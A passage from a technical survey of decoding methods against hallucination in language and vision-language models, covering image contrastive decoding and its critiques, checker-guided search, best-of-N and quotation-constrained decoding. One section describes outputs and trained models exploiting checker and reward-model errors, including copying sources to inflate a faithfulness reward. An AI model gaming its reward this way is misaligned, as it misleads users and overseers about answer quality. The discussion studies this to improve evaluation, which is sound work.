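The rows marked "training" come from a further step, in which the model learns from its own outputs without human labels. For each of 10,000 training pairs, the researchers used M3ID to write the preferred caption. For the rejected one, they kept that caption's first sentence and had the model continue it without the image. If the two captions hadn't shared that sentence, they would have had too little in common for the model to learn much from comparing them.

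They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred caption, l the rejected one, p the model in training and p₀ the model before training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred caption becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

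The training hardly changed the captions, but it raised POPE accuracy by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one, even though it included no yes/no questions. This complicates the argument in *DeAL* that decoding should take over from training, since here the decoding method also produced training data. A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA that another group had trained on human preferences scored 83.8% on POPE, higher than either version of M3ID, though that training required labelled data.

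### The case that the gains are not grounding

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that image contrast doesn't make models invent fewer objects. They tested visual contrastive decoding and two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding subtracts a prediction made with a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding subtracts one made with only the image tokens that receive little attention.

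Under greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to 28.2% of the random COCO questions when given only the noisy image, compared with 39.2% for the clear image. The noise had evidently hidden real objects rather than made the model report typical objects that weren't there, and subtracting the resulting "No" answers pushed the model towards "Yes".

Pushing a model towards "Yes" raises accuracy if it answers "No" too often and lowers accuracy if it answers "Yes" too often. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Yin and colleagues built two controls unrelated to the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table shows accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent.

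| Method | COCO random, accuracy | "Yes" | GQA adversarial, accuracy | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 80.5 | 55.9 |
| Close answers changed to "Yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

On the COCO questions, changing the close answers worked better than the contrast. The prompt helped this model less, but it improved the 13-billion-parameter version by 3.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the contrast. On the GQA questions, where the model already leaned towards "Yes", the contrast and both controls made the results worse.

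Across the nine combinations of image collection and question type, visual contrastive decoding lowered the 7B model's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points under greedy decoding. It raised accuracy on only two, the random and popular COCO questions, where the model had answered "Yes" only about 40% of the time.

Their second finding explains why earlier papers nevertheless reported large gains. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a probability of 8.8% to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No", the correct answer. Greedy decoding always picks "No", but sampling picks "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility cut-off is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so it removes "Yes" and sampling always picks "No". This raises accuracy on the question from 91.2% to 100% without any contribution from the contrast. The same happens on any yes/no question where the less likely answer has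 a probability below about 9.1%.

Yin and colleagues measured this effect by applying the cut-off to ordinary sampling, with no contrast. Averaged over the nine combinations, the cut-off alone raised the 7B model's accuracy by 1.6 points and the full method by 1.8. For the 13B model, the gains were 1.5 and 2.3 points. For the 7B model, ordinary greedy decoding, which needs only one pass, matched or beat sampling with the contrast on eight of the nine combinations.

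Leng and colleagues' supplementary tests fit this explanation. On the hallucination part of the MME benchmark, varying α between 0.25 and 1 made no clear difference to the score. Raising the cut-off from a tenth to a half of the most likely token's probability increased the score from 592 to 635.

Captioning is a better test of the method because there is no "Yes" answer to favour. Under greedy decoding, visual contrastive decoding raised the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%. Under sampling, it raised the share from 23.2% to 25.8%, while the cut-off alone lowered it to 22.4%.

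Two groups that tested the method against their own competing methods also found that it made results worse. In *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it raised the share of long captions with an invented object from 54.6% to 59.8%. In *SECOND* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), it lowered accuracy on 500 general questions about images from 76.4% to 72.9% for one model and from 74.6% to 55.0% for another. By contrast, when Leng and colleagues had GPT-4V grade descriptions of 24 images, the accuracy grade for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10 with the method. That comparison used sampling, so the cut-off may have caused the improvement.

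Yin and colleagues go too far when they say that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucinations. Their controls show only that the POPE gains don't prove better grounding. The cut-off also explains less on some questions than the paper suggests. On the random COCO questions, it accounts for 1.8 points of the 7B model's 4.2-point gain under sampling, and much of the rest probably comes from the push towards "Yes".

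The direction in which the contrast shifts answers also varies between models. Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. Judging from Leng and colleagues' figures for InstructBLIP, another early model, the contrast reduced the number of absent objects the model said were present from about 267 to 154 out of 1,500, without changing how many present objects it correctly confirmed. Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024) report in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* that noisy images made InstructBLIP more inclined to answer "Yes". Subtracting its predictions for such images would therefore push it towards "No".

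### How far the criticism reaches M3ID

Yin and colleagues did not test M3ID, whose baseline samples at a temperature of 0.2 and so is much closer to greedy decoding than the baselines of the methods they criticise. In the cell phone example, that temperature would cut the probability of the wrong answer from 8.8% to less than 0.001%. A shift towards greedy decoding can therefore explain little of M3ID's gain.

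The share of "Yes" answers is a more serious concern. The 13B model answered "Yes" to 83.7% of the POPE questions, although "Yes" was correct for only half of them, and M3ID reduced this to 61.8%. By the formulas above, the share of absent objects that the model said were present fell from 69.9% to 34.3%, and the share of present objects it correctly confirmed fell from 97.5% to 89.3%. Better grounding would reduce the number of false objects, but so would an instruction to answer "No" when in doubt.

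A rough calculation can estimate how much such a shift could improve accuracy. Suppose the model scores each object and answers "Yes" when the score is above a threshold, and the scores for present and absent objects form two bell curves of equal width. The 13B model's original error rates then imply that the centers of the curves are 1.44 standard deviations apart. Raising only the threshold, until 61.8% of the answers are "Yes", would increase accuracy from 63.8% to about 75%, compared with 77.5% for M3ID. For the 7B model, the same calculation gives about 73%, more than M3ID's 70.3%.

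The calculation assumes bell curves and pools questions of different difficulty, so it can't replace an experiment. But it suggests that most of M3ID's gain on POPE could come from correcting a tendency to answer "Yes". Testing this would take little effort. The experiment would reverse Yin and colleagues' two controls by adding "Answer No if possible" to the prompt and, separately, using a rule that changes close answers to "No". Favero and colleagues don't report results for either control.

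The paper also does not give the threshold used on POPE. It must have been higher than the 0.3 used for captions, because the more likely answer to a yes/no question almost always has a probability of at least 0.5, and a threshold of 0.3 would have switched the correction off almost every time.

The caption results are more convincing. M3ID reduced the share of the 13B model's captions with an invented object by 5.3 points, with only a small loss of coverage. The change of decoding is unlikely to account for the whole improvement, because replacing full sampling with greedy decoding reduced this share by only 1.6 points in Yin and colleagues' tests, and M3ID's baseline was already closer to greedy decoding than full sampling is. The M3ID paper doesn't include the greedy baseline needed to settle this.

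### Subtracting other images

Later methods subtract predictions made from something other than a noisy or missing image. Lee and colleagues compared four options: the noisy image, no image, a copy shrunk by a factor of 32 and enlarged again, and a copy into which an image editor had inserted the object in question. With InstructBLIP, all four corrected more answers than they made wrong, but each made some correct answers wrong, which the researchers warn could mislead users.

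They report gains for LLaVA-1.5 from a baseline of 83.2% on POPE's random questions, close to the 83.3% and 83.6% that other groups got with sampling. With their contrast against no image, the model scored 87.1%, 85.6% and 82.7% on the random, popular and adversarial questions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% with greedy decoding alone. Small differences between papers mean little, but this comparison gives no sign that the contrast improved on greedy decoding.

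Zhao and colleagues subtract the prediction made with a different image. They argue that a noisy copy still contains part of the real scene, which the subtraction then removes by mistake. When they had models describe the distorted image, over 30% of the image-related words also appeared in descriptions of the original, compared with about 0.1% for a different image. A different image should still trigger the same language habits, such as mentioning a computer in an office.

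The contrast weight runs from 1 to 3 and is larger when the two predictions are more alike, the reverse of AdaCAD's rule for documents. If the predictions are almost identical, the software turns the contrast off, on the assumption that grammar determines the next token. A second image chosen at random works about as well as the least similar one in a database, so the method is easy to set up. It adds about 10% to the running time when the software processes both images as a batch.

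The method fails the first control on POPE. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with sampling to 87.9%, 84.8% and 78.6% on the three types of question, averaged over the three image collections. Plain greedy decoding averaged 88.4%, 85.0% and 81.1% in Yin and colleagues' tests, and the two groups' baselines with sampling were within half a point of each other.

The caption results are more promising. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 54.6% to 43.8%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 72.6% to 75.0% and caption length hardly changed. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding seems unlikely to explain all of these results. But the gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model from 2025, whose share of captions with an invented object fell from 41.2% to 39.4%. The scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 captions,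 so this 1.8-point difference would be nine captions.

SECOND, the method of Park and colleagues, contrasts different resolutions of the same image. The model first receives a coarse version, and the software uses the model's attention to choose which areas to add at a higher resolution. The software repeats this step up to four times and then amplifies the differences between successive predictions. Because the coarse version is a weak view of the real scene, the method is meant to sharpen perception rather than suppress the prior.

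The paper reports results with and without the contrast, so the effects of the two steps can be separated. On the popular COCO questions, choosing areas without a contrast raised the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT from 87.7% to 88.6%. The model confirmed more of the present objects (80.1% instead of 78.8%) and slightly fewer of the absent ones (2.9% instead of 3.4%). A shift towards one answer can't produce both changes. Adding the contrast raised accuracy further, to 89.7%, but the model confirmed 5.7% of the absent objects, and its share of "Yes" answers rose from 41.5% to 45.4%. This second step looks like the push that Yin and colleagues describe.

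On the 500 general questions where visual contrastive decoding hurt performance, SECOND raised LLaVA-NeXT's score from 76.4% to 77.5%, a gain of about five questions. SECOND is at least safer on these questions, but its advantage is small.

None of these studies includes a model newer than Qwen2.5-VL, and the gains may well shrink on stronger models, as they did with documents.

### Controls to run before adopting an image contrast

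A developer can check this kind of method with a few hundred labelled images from the intended use. Only the contrast needs a second pass through the model, so the controls require little computation.

1. Run the unmodified model with greedy decoding, and run the contrast with greedy decoding too. If plain greedy decoding does as well as the contrast, there is no reason to pay for two passes.
2. If the system has to sample, run ordinary sampling with the plausibility cut-off and no contrast, at the same temperature. Only the improvement beyond this result can come from the contrast.
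3. Record how often the model gives each answer. If the contrast changes the share of "Yes" answers, try to reproduce the change without it, by a prompt that asks for the favoured answer or by a rule that decides close cases in its favour. Set the rule's margin on separate questions so that it yields the same share of "Yes" answers as the contrast. The contrast has improved the use of the image only if it is more accurate at that share.
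4. Count the wrong answers that the contrast corrects and the correct answers that it breaks. A method that corrects 12 and breaks 2 has the same net gain as one that corrects 60 and breaks 50, but the second result could easily be chance, and its users would meet 50 new errors. For captions, count those that gain an invented object and those that lose one, and check that the captions are no shorter and mention as many of the real objects as before.

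## Searching for outputs that pass a checker

A checker compares a candidate answer with the document or image in a separate step, so it can favour the right answer even if the model ignored that evidence. Software can generate several candidates and keep the one the checker scores highest. Contrasting two predictions can only amplify an influence that the evidence already has on the model.

### Choosing each token by looking ahead

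Huang and colleagues describe decoding as a search through possible texts that starts from the prompt. At each step of their method, DeAL, the software does the following:

1. It takes the k most probable next tokens.
2. It extends each of them by up to l more tokens with greedy decoding.
3. It runs the checker on each extended text, which gives a score h.
4. It adds λ times this score to the log probability of the text up to and including the candidate token.
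5. It keeps the candidate with the highest total and starts again from there.

The total for a candidate at position t is therefore

c(yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | prompt) + λ × h(y₁…yₜ₊ₗ)

The look-ahead is necessary because no checker can predict from a summary's first word whether the rest will be faithful or stay within ten words.

Suppose "Two" has a log probability of −1.0 and "Three" has one of −2.5. The document lists three wins, so the checker gives "Two" a score of 0 and "Three" a score of 1. With λ = 1, the totals are −1.0 and −1.5, so the software still picks "Two". With λ = 2, they are −1.0 and −0.5, so it picks "Three". The answer changes once λ exceeds 1.5, the difference between the two log probabilities.

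The search works even if the document has had no effect on the model. If "Two" and "Three" keep their prior probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, the difference in log probability is 2.08, and any λ above that gives "Three". If someone then edits the document to list a fourth win, a reliable checker will favour "Four". The system depends on the document through the checker. The search fails if the checker is wrong or the right answer isn't among the k candidates.

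### Keywords and length limits

Huang and colleagues first tested requirements that a program can check exactly, using small models from 2023. In one task, the prompt always listed three to five words, and the model had to write a sentence containing all of them. With ten candidates per step and a look-ahead of 32 tokens, search raised the share of sentences that contained every word from 0.71 to 0.85 for MPT-7B, from 0.62 to 0.80 for Falcon-7B and from 0.30 to 0.51 for Dolly-v2-3B. The weakest model gained the most but still failed about half the time, since search can choose only among continuations that the model generates.

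In the other task, the models had to summarise 176 news articles from XSum in at most ten words each. The checker counted words, and the software considered five candidates per step. In the table, "search" means the prompt did not mention the limit, and "faithful" is the share of summaries that a human annotator judged consistent with the article.

| Model | Method | Limit met | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
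| Falcon-7B | Prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Falcon-7B | Search | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Falcon-7B | Both | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MPT-7B | Prompt | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| MPT-7B | Search | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MPT-7B | Both | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Search enforced the limit better than the prompt did, but it made Falcon's summaries much less faithful. Huang and colleagues explain that these models tend to write long summaries, so their five most probable tokens seldom lead to a good short one unless the prompt asks for one. For an article about the poet Rob Donn, who was born in 1714, search alone produced "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver", while search with the instruction produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work".

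The faithfulness scores are all consistent with a sample of 29 summaries per method. If that was the sample size, Falcon wrote 23 faithful summaries with the prompt, 14 with search and 21 with both. The drop to 14 is probably real, but the difference between 23 and 21 could easily be chance. ChatGPT rated all the summaries highly factual, so it would have been useless as a checker here.

A checker enforces only the requirement it scores. When few candidates meet that requirement, the search will accept an unfaithful candidate that does. A developer who enforces a length or format in a grounded system should therefore also state it in the prompt and score faithfulness in the same search.

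### The same reward in search and in training

The DeAL paper argues that controlling the output is more dependable than training. If so, search should beat training when both pursue the same goal. Huang and colleagues compared the two on Dolly-v2-3B. They trained a small reward model on people's choices between responses, to score how helpful and harmless a response is. They used it as the checker in the search and, separately, as the reward for reinforcement learning, which changes Dolly's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

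| Method | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Search | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Every score is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each test probably used 30 responses. If so, search was ahead by one response on harmlessness and behind by five on helpfulness. That is too little data to rank the two methods or to show that search is more reliable.

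The choice of reward mattered more. Helpfulness fell from 0.43 to 0.33 when the search used a reward for harmlessness alone, and harmlessness fell from 0.33 to 0.10 when it used a reward for helpfulness alone.

### Searching with a grounding checker

A developer can apply the search to grounding by replacing the word count with a checker that compares the text with the document. Current checkers usually split the text into claims and estimate the probability that the document entails each one. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version that averages these probabilities.

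An average can hide a serious error. If nine claims in a contract summary have a probability of 0.95 and a wrong price has 0.05, the average is 0.86. Adding ten more correct claims raises it to 0.91, so a search could improve its score by padding the summary without correcting the price. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) proposes a checker with a stricter rule, which flags the whole response if even one claim is confidently contradicted. That rule is probably safer in a search.

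The best human evaluation of such a search is older than DeAL. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, used the same look-ahead formula with BART, a summarisation model of 406 million parameters. Their checker measured how closely the words of the completed summary matched words in the article. They compared three methods:

- Beam search keeps the ten most probable partial summaries at each step and outputs the most probable complete one.
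- Reranking takes the ten summaries that beam search ends with and outputs the one that a combination of four checkers scores highest.
- Look-ahead adds the checker's score to each step of the beam search.

Three people judged each of 200 summaries per method. On XSum, they found no factual error in 43.5% of the summaries from beam search, 49.5% after reranking and 56.5% with look-ahead. Reranking's gain over beam search is only 12 summaries and may be chance, but look-ahead's gain of 26 is less likely to be. Another evaluation rated the look-ahead summaries the most informative, so the improvement did not come from leaving things out. The look-ahead summaries also copied somewhat more of the article's wording.

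More than 40% of the look-ahead summaries still contained an error. XSum is a hard case because the model learned from reference summaries that often contain unsupported statements. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 98.0% of the beam search summaries were already free of errors, and both methods raised this to only 98.5%.

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) explores more continuations before committing to a token. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. In each trial, the software follows a promising branch, adds new tokens at its end, scores the result with a hallucination detector and updates the average score of every token along the branch. After a fixed number of trials, it picks the candidate for the next token that it visited most often.

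They tested it with Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, on conversations in which each reply had to draw on a supplied passage. The average human rating for groundedness rose from 1.95 to 2.37 on a three-point scale. ChatGPT scored 2.62 without search, so switching to a stronger model would have helped more. The evidence is fairly weak because two of the three raters co-wrote the paper.

More recent methods often use similar signals without searching over candidates. *COMPASS* (2025) runs a hallucination detector during decoding and rescales selected attention heads when the risk is high. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the checker with the log ratio between the model's predictions with and without a stated principle. This is essentially the contrast used in context-aware decoding, so it can't correct a model that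 the principle doesn't influence.

### Generating whole answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a checker. The software draws N complete answers, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no logits and no control over individual tokens, so it also works with closed-weight models.

If the model gives the right answer, "Three", in 40% of runs, the chance that at least one of five answers is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If it answers "Three" in only 2% of runs, the chance is 10% with five answers and 45% with 30. The checker then has to recognise the right answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. But in reinforcement learning, a less accurate reward model can produce better results.

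Long answers are harder because every part has to be right in the same sample. If an answer has ten sentences, and each independently has a 70% chance of being free of errors, only 2.8% of answers will have no errors. Generating 30 answers then gives a 58% chance of getting at least one without errors. If the software instead generates five versions of each sentence and keeps a correct one before moving on, the chance rises to 98%, with one sixth as much text. This calculation assumes a perfect checker that can judge incomplete answers.

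### Judging unfinished text

That assumption often fails. Wan and colleagues measured the effect by running their search on XSum with the checker applied only to the words written so far. DAE, a checker not used in the search, flagged errors in 64.1% of the summaries, compared with 65.4% for ordinary greedy decoding. The rate fell to 60.5% when the software completed each summary before scoring it, so most of the benefit came from this look-ahead.

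Qiu, Lu and colleagues (*TreeBoN*, 2024) found a similar problem with reward models for general response quality. For responses of more than 128 tokens, the score of the first third had little correlation with the score of the whole. They attribute this to training, since developers usually train reward models on complete responses. Software that discards responses with low-scoring beginnings would therefore often discard the best answers.

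*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive correlation between the scores of partial and complete answers. The paper credits process reward models, which judge intermediate steps, but its harmlessness reward model was a general-purpose one trained on human preferences. The type of reward model therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, so developers should measure this correlation for their own checker and typical answer length.

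Training the checker on unfinished text can also help. Choi and colleagues trained theirs to mark the point where a reply stops following the passage. They cut off correct replies at random places, let a model complete them at a high temperature, and labelled only the added tokens as unsupported. A checker trained with a single label for the whole reply may learn to treat the correct opening as part of the error. With the same simple search, their checker raised an automatic groundedness score to 87.9, compared with 83.5 for one trained on randomly shortened replies.

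### Reward models for images

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, avoid unfinished text by scoring only at the ends of sentences. They repeat DeAL's objection to relying on training and prompts, and apply search to image captions. The software samples up to 30 versions of the next sentence, scores the caption with each version added, and keeps the best. The score is

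s = w × r_hal + (1 − w) × r_rec

Here r_hal comes from a reward model trained to give higher scores to captions without invented objects, and r_rec estimates how many of the objects found by a separate object detector appear in the caption. The user sets w between 0 and 1. The table gives results on COCO photographs as percentages. "Coverage" is the share of real objects that the captions mention.

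| Model and method | Invented objects | Captions with one | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy with instruction | 13.5 | 44.0 | 80.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, search, w = 1 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, search, w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, search, w = 0 | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, greedy | 5.8 | 20.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, search, w = 1 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 69.5 |

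These results are more convincing than those for image contrast. The baseline is greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's captions did not get shorter, and with w = 0.25 the share of invented objects in them fell by half with no loss of coverage. In the same test, the share was 15.8% with visual contrastive decoding, slightly worse than with greedy decoding.

With w = 0, the search scored captions only on coverage and made them much less accurate. It added a train car, tracks, people and a bridge to the caption for a photograph of a hillside in autumn. As with the ten-word limit, the search met the requirement it scored but made the output worse on another that it didn't score.

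Search also compares well with training on this task. Another group had fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on POVID, a dataset of good and bad captions, and reported that 5.4% of the objects it mentioned were invented and 31.8% of its captions contained an invented object. Mañas and colleagues, who searched using a reward model trained partly on POVID, got 4.5% and 18.2%. But the fine-tuned model needs no search, and its coverage on this test is unknown, so it may have mentioned more of the real objects.

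The gain was much smaller for Llama 3.2 Vision, whose developers had already trained it on examples of visual grounding. That training had evidently achieved much of what search did for the older model. Without search, 5.8% of the objects in Llama's greedy captions were invented, though these captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image.

Scoring each sentence was far more efficient than scoring whole captions. Choosing from five candidates for each sentence produced fewer invented objects than choosing the best of 30 complete captions, as expected from the calculation with ten sentences. However, Mañas and colleagues checked only whether objects were present, not whether their colour, number or position was correct.

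### Outputs that exploit the checker

A search keeps whatever scores highest, including text that the checker wrongly approves. Wan and colleagues showed this by reranking summaries with one checker at a time. When they ranked ten XSum summaries per article by FactCC, a trained classifier of factual consistency, the average FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 41.9. Scores from the three other checkers barely changed, and DAE still flagged errors in 63.5% of the summaries. FactCC may detect some errors that the others miss, but such a large gain that no other checker confirms is more likely to reflect FactCC's mistakes.

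Search can make summaries less faithful. Wan and colleagues report that when Falke and colleagues reranked summaries with entailment models in 2019, their best-ranking model increased the number of unfaithful summaries by 3%. Falke and colleagues attributed this partly to the entailment models' reliance on shared words.

The risk of accepting an ungrounded answer is greatest when the model rarely produces grounded ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of grounded answers and 5% of ungrounded ones. If 40% of the model's answers to a question are grounded, then of 1,000 answers, 360 grounded and 30 ungrounded ones pass, so 8% of accepted answers are ungrounded. If only 2% are grounded, 18 grounded and 49 ungrounded ones pass, so 73% of accepted answers are ungrounded.

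More attempts then make an ungrounded answer more likely. A system that makes one attempt at the harder question, and gives no answer if the checker rejects it, returns an ungrounded answer 5% of the time. If it keeps trying until an answer passes, up to 30 times, this rises to 64%, assuming the checker's errors are independent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly warns that a larger N in best-of-N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N increased, though it used a model with only 270 million parameters and a test based on film reviews.

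The effect doesn't always appear at moderate numbers of candidates. The reward model that Mañas and colleagues used for invented objects scored the better caption higher in 82% of held-out pairs and in 68% of pairs from another dataset. Even so, the rate of invented objects kept falling as they increased the number of candidates per sentence from 3 to 30.

A checker can also judge every sentence correctly and still reward poor answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning with a faithfulness checker as the reward. Sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as those they copied from the sources, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward. All the baseline training methods raised the reward, but two language models acting as judges preferred none of the resulting answers to those of the untrained model.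 The paper's remedy is to give credit only for sentences the model wrote itself.

A search also favors copying, because a sentence copied from the document will almost always pass a check for support, even if it doesn't answer the question. This may be harmless in a tool that quotes contracts, but in other tools the search needs a second score for whether the text answers the question.

Wan and colleagues reduced the problem by combining four checkers, weighted to fit human judgements. Reranking with the combination improved all four scores, but this isn't independent evidence of better outputs, because the same scores were used to select them. Developers should therefore reserve at least one checker for evaluation and have people read a sample of the accepted answers. If the search score keeps rising with more candidates but the reserved checker's score doesn't, the search is selecting answers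 that benefit from errors in the checkers it uses.

### Where to spend the computation

Looking ahead at every token takes a lot of computation. With five candidates and a look-ahead of 32 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens requires generating up to 16,000 extra tokens, while choosing the best of 30 complete answers requires 3,000. Processing candidates in parallel shortens the wait. Wan and colleagues measured 0.39 seconds per summary with greedy decoding, 0.77 with beam search and reranking, and 3.00 with look-ahead. For image captions, Mañas and colleagues measured 1.35 seconds with greedy decoding, 6.79 with ten candidates per sentence, and 14.78 with 30. Ten candidates already reduced invented objects to 5.8%, so adding 20 more brought little further improvement.

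Tree search can reduce the computation needed by abandoning poor candidates early. Qiu and colleagues score partial responses with a model trained on human preferences at the token level, instead of an ordinary reward model. When their search used as much computation as best-of-128, GPT-4 preferred its results in 62% of comparisons. When it used only 6.3% as much, GPT-4 preferred its results in about 55%, but the standard error is nearly 3 points, so this may be no better than a tie.

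Quamar and colleagues keep the total number of candidates fixed but generate most of them at the start of the response. For a response in four blocks, the software might generate six candidates for the first block, then three, two and one, instead of three for each. They compared this method with best-of-30 on eight models and four tasks, measuring how often each method's responses beat those of the unmodified model. Their method had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. On school mathematics problems with Mistral-7B, its win rate was 77.2%, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30.

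None of these four tasks tests grounding, but Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in short replies. Applying their search to only the first five tokens raised the automatic groundedness score from 75.7 to 85.9, and applying it to the first 32 raised the score to 91.8. An early error can cause errors in everything after it, so it makes sense to search harder at the beginning. In a long summary, though, a new name or number can appear in any sentence, and if the schedule leaves only one candidate for the last block, the checker can't be used to select a better one.

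A developer who can train the model can run the search once to create training data, instead of running it for every answer. Wan and colleagues used their look-ahead search to write summaries and trained BART on these alongside the human-written ones. With greedy decoding, the trained model took 0.49 seconds per summary. DAE flagged errors in 58.0% of its summaries, compared with 65.4% for ordinary greedy decoding and 52.5% for the search itself. The trained model kept more than half of the search's improvement in about one sixth of the running time.

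## Restricting answers to quotations, and declining when evidence is missing

A search with a checker can't guarantee a grounded answer, because the checker sometimes approves an ungrounded one. Software can guarantee only what it can test exactly, such as whether a string of words occurs in a document. It can therefore ensure that every quotation is genuine. It can also decline to answer when the evidence is missing or too weak.

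### Setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero

Before picking each token, constrained decoding software works out which tokens would keep the text within a rule. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. No temperature or sampling method can then produce a forbidden token. Serving software already does this for formats such as JSON. *SGLang* (2023) describes how such software converts the rule into a finite-state machine, which records how far the text has got and which tokens may follow.

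*ChopChop* (2025) calls constrained decoding sound if every text it outputs satisfies the rule, and complete if it can output every text that does. Prompts and fine-tuning can't guarantee soundness, so the argument in *DeAL* is right on this point.

Suppose the Argentina document reads "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022", each word, year and comma is one token, and the rule is that the answer must be a continuous piece of the document:

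1. At the start, the model may use any token in the document. "Two", "Three" and "Four" are not in it, so their probabilities become zero.
2. If the model picks "1978", it may then stop or write the comma, the only token that follows "1978" in the document.
3. After the comma come "1986", "and" and "2022", and the model may stop at any point.

The model can therefore answer "1978, 1986 and 2022" but not "Three". A pure quotation rule forbids that correct answer along with the wrong ones. It also forbids "in 1986", which is true, because "in" appears only before "1978" in the source.

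The rescaled probabilities are a poor guide to the model's confidence. If "Argentina", "1978" and "won" had probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.0001 before the constraint, and every other word in the document had a probability of zero, rescaling would raise the three to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, even though all of them were originally very unlikely. As with a length limit, it helps to state the rule in the prompt too.

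For a large collection, the software needs a fast way to look up which tokens may come next. An FM-index, a compressed form of the text, can list every token that follows a given string. According to *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022), the index needs no separate copy of the original text. In an example from *1-PAGER* (2023), after the model writes "Ten", it can continue only with a separator or a token that follows "Ten" somewhere in the collection.

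Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, use such an index to let a model alternate between its own words and quotations. They define the probability of an output y, given a prompt x and a collection K, as

p(y | x, K) = (1/Z) × p(y | x) × Π 1ₖ(q)

The product runs over the quotations q in the output. The factor 1ₖ(q) is 1 if the quotation is in the collection and 0 if it isn't, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one.

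They write that zeroing forbidden tokens one at a time samples from this distribution, but the two can differ a lot. Suppose the model gives "Argentina" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of a quotation and "1978" a probability of 0.1. After "Argentina", the model's likely continuation is "has won twice", but the only permitted token is "won", which has a probability of just 0.01. If all the remaining tokens have a probability of 1, the two quotations have weights of 0.009 and 0.1, so the formula selects the one starting with "1978" 92% of the time. Token-by-token zeroing selects "Argentina" 90% of the time, because it chooses the first token before the constraint rules out the likely continuation. Jain and colleagues reduce this risk with beam search.

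### What a genuine quotation can get wrong

The constraint guarantees that the words occur in the source, but they may still be irrelevant, as "the World Cup" would be, or incomplete. For example, "1978, 1986" is a quotation from the Argentina document, but a reader would conclude from it that Argentina had won only twice.

The model can also misread what it quotes. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the model was asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible. It retrieved "Sarah was 90 years old when Isaac was born" and "Abraham was 100 years old when Isaac was born", and then answered "Sarah and Abraham".

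Quoting whole sentences prevents misleading cuts, but a reader who sees only "He has 7M followers on Twitter" can't tell who "He" is. Jain and colleagues therefore also used a collection of passages that a language model had rewritten as self-contained statements, such as "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter". If the model made a mistake in rewriting a passage, an exact quotation from the collection can repeat it.

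### Free answers with checked quotations

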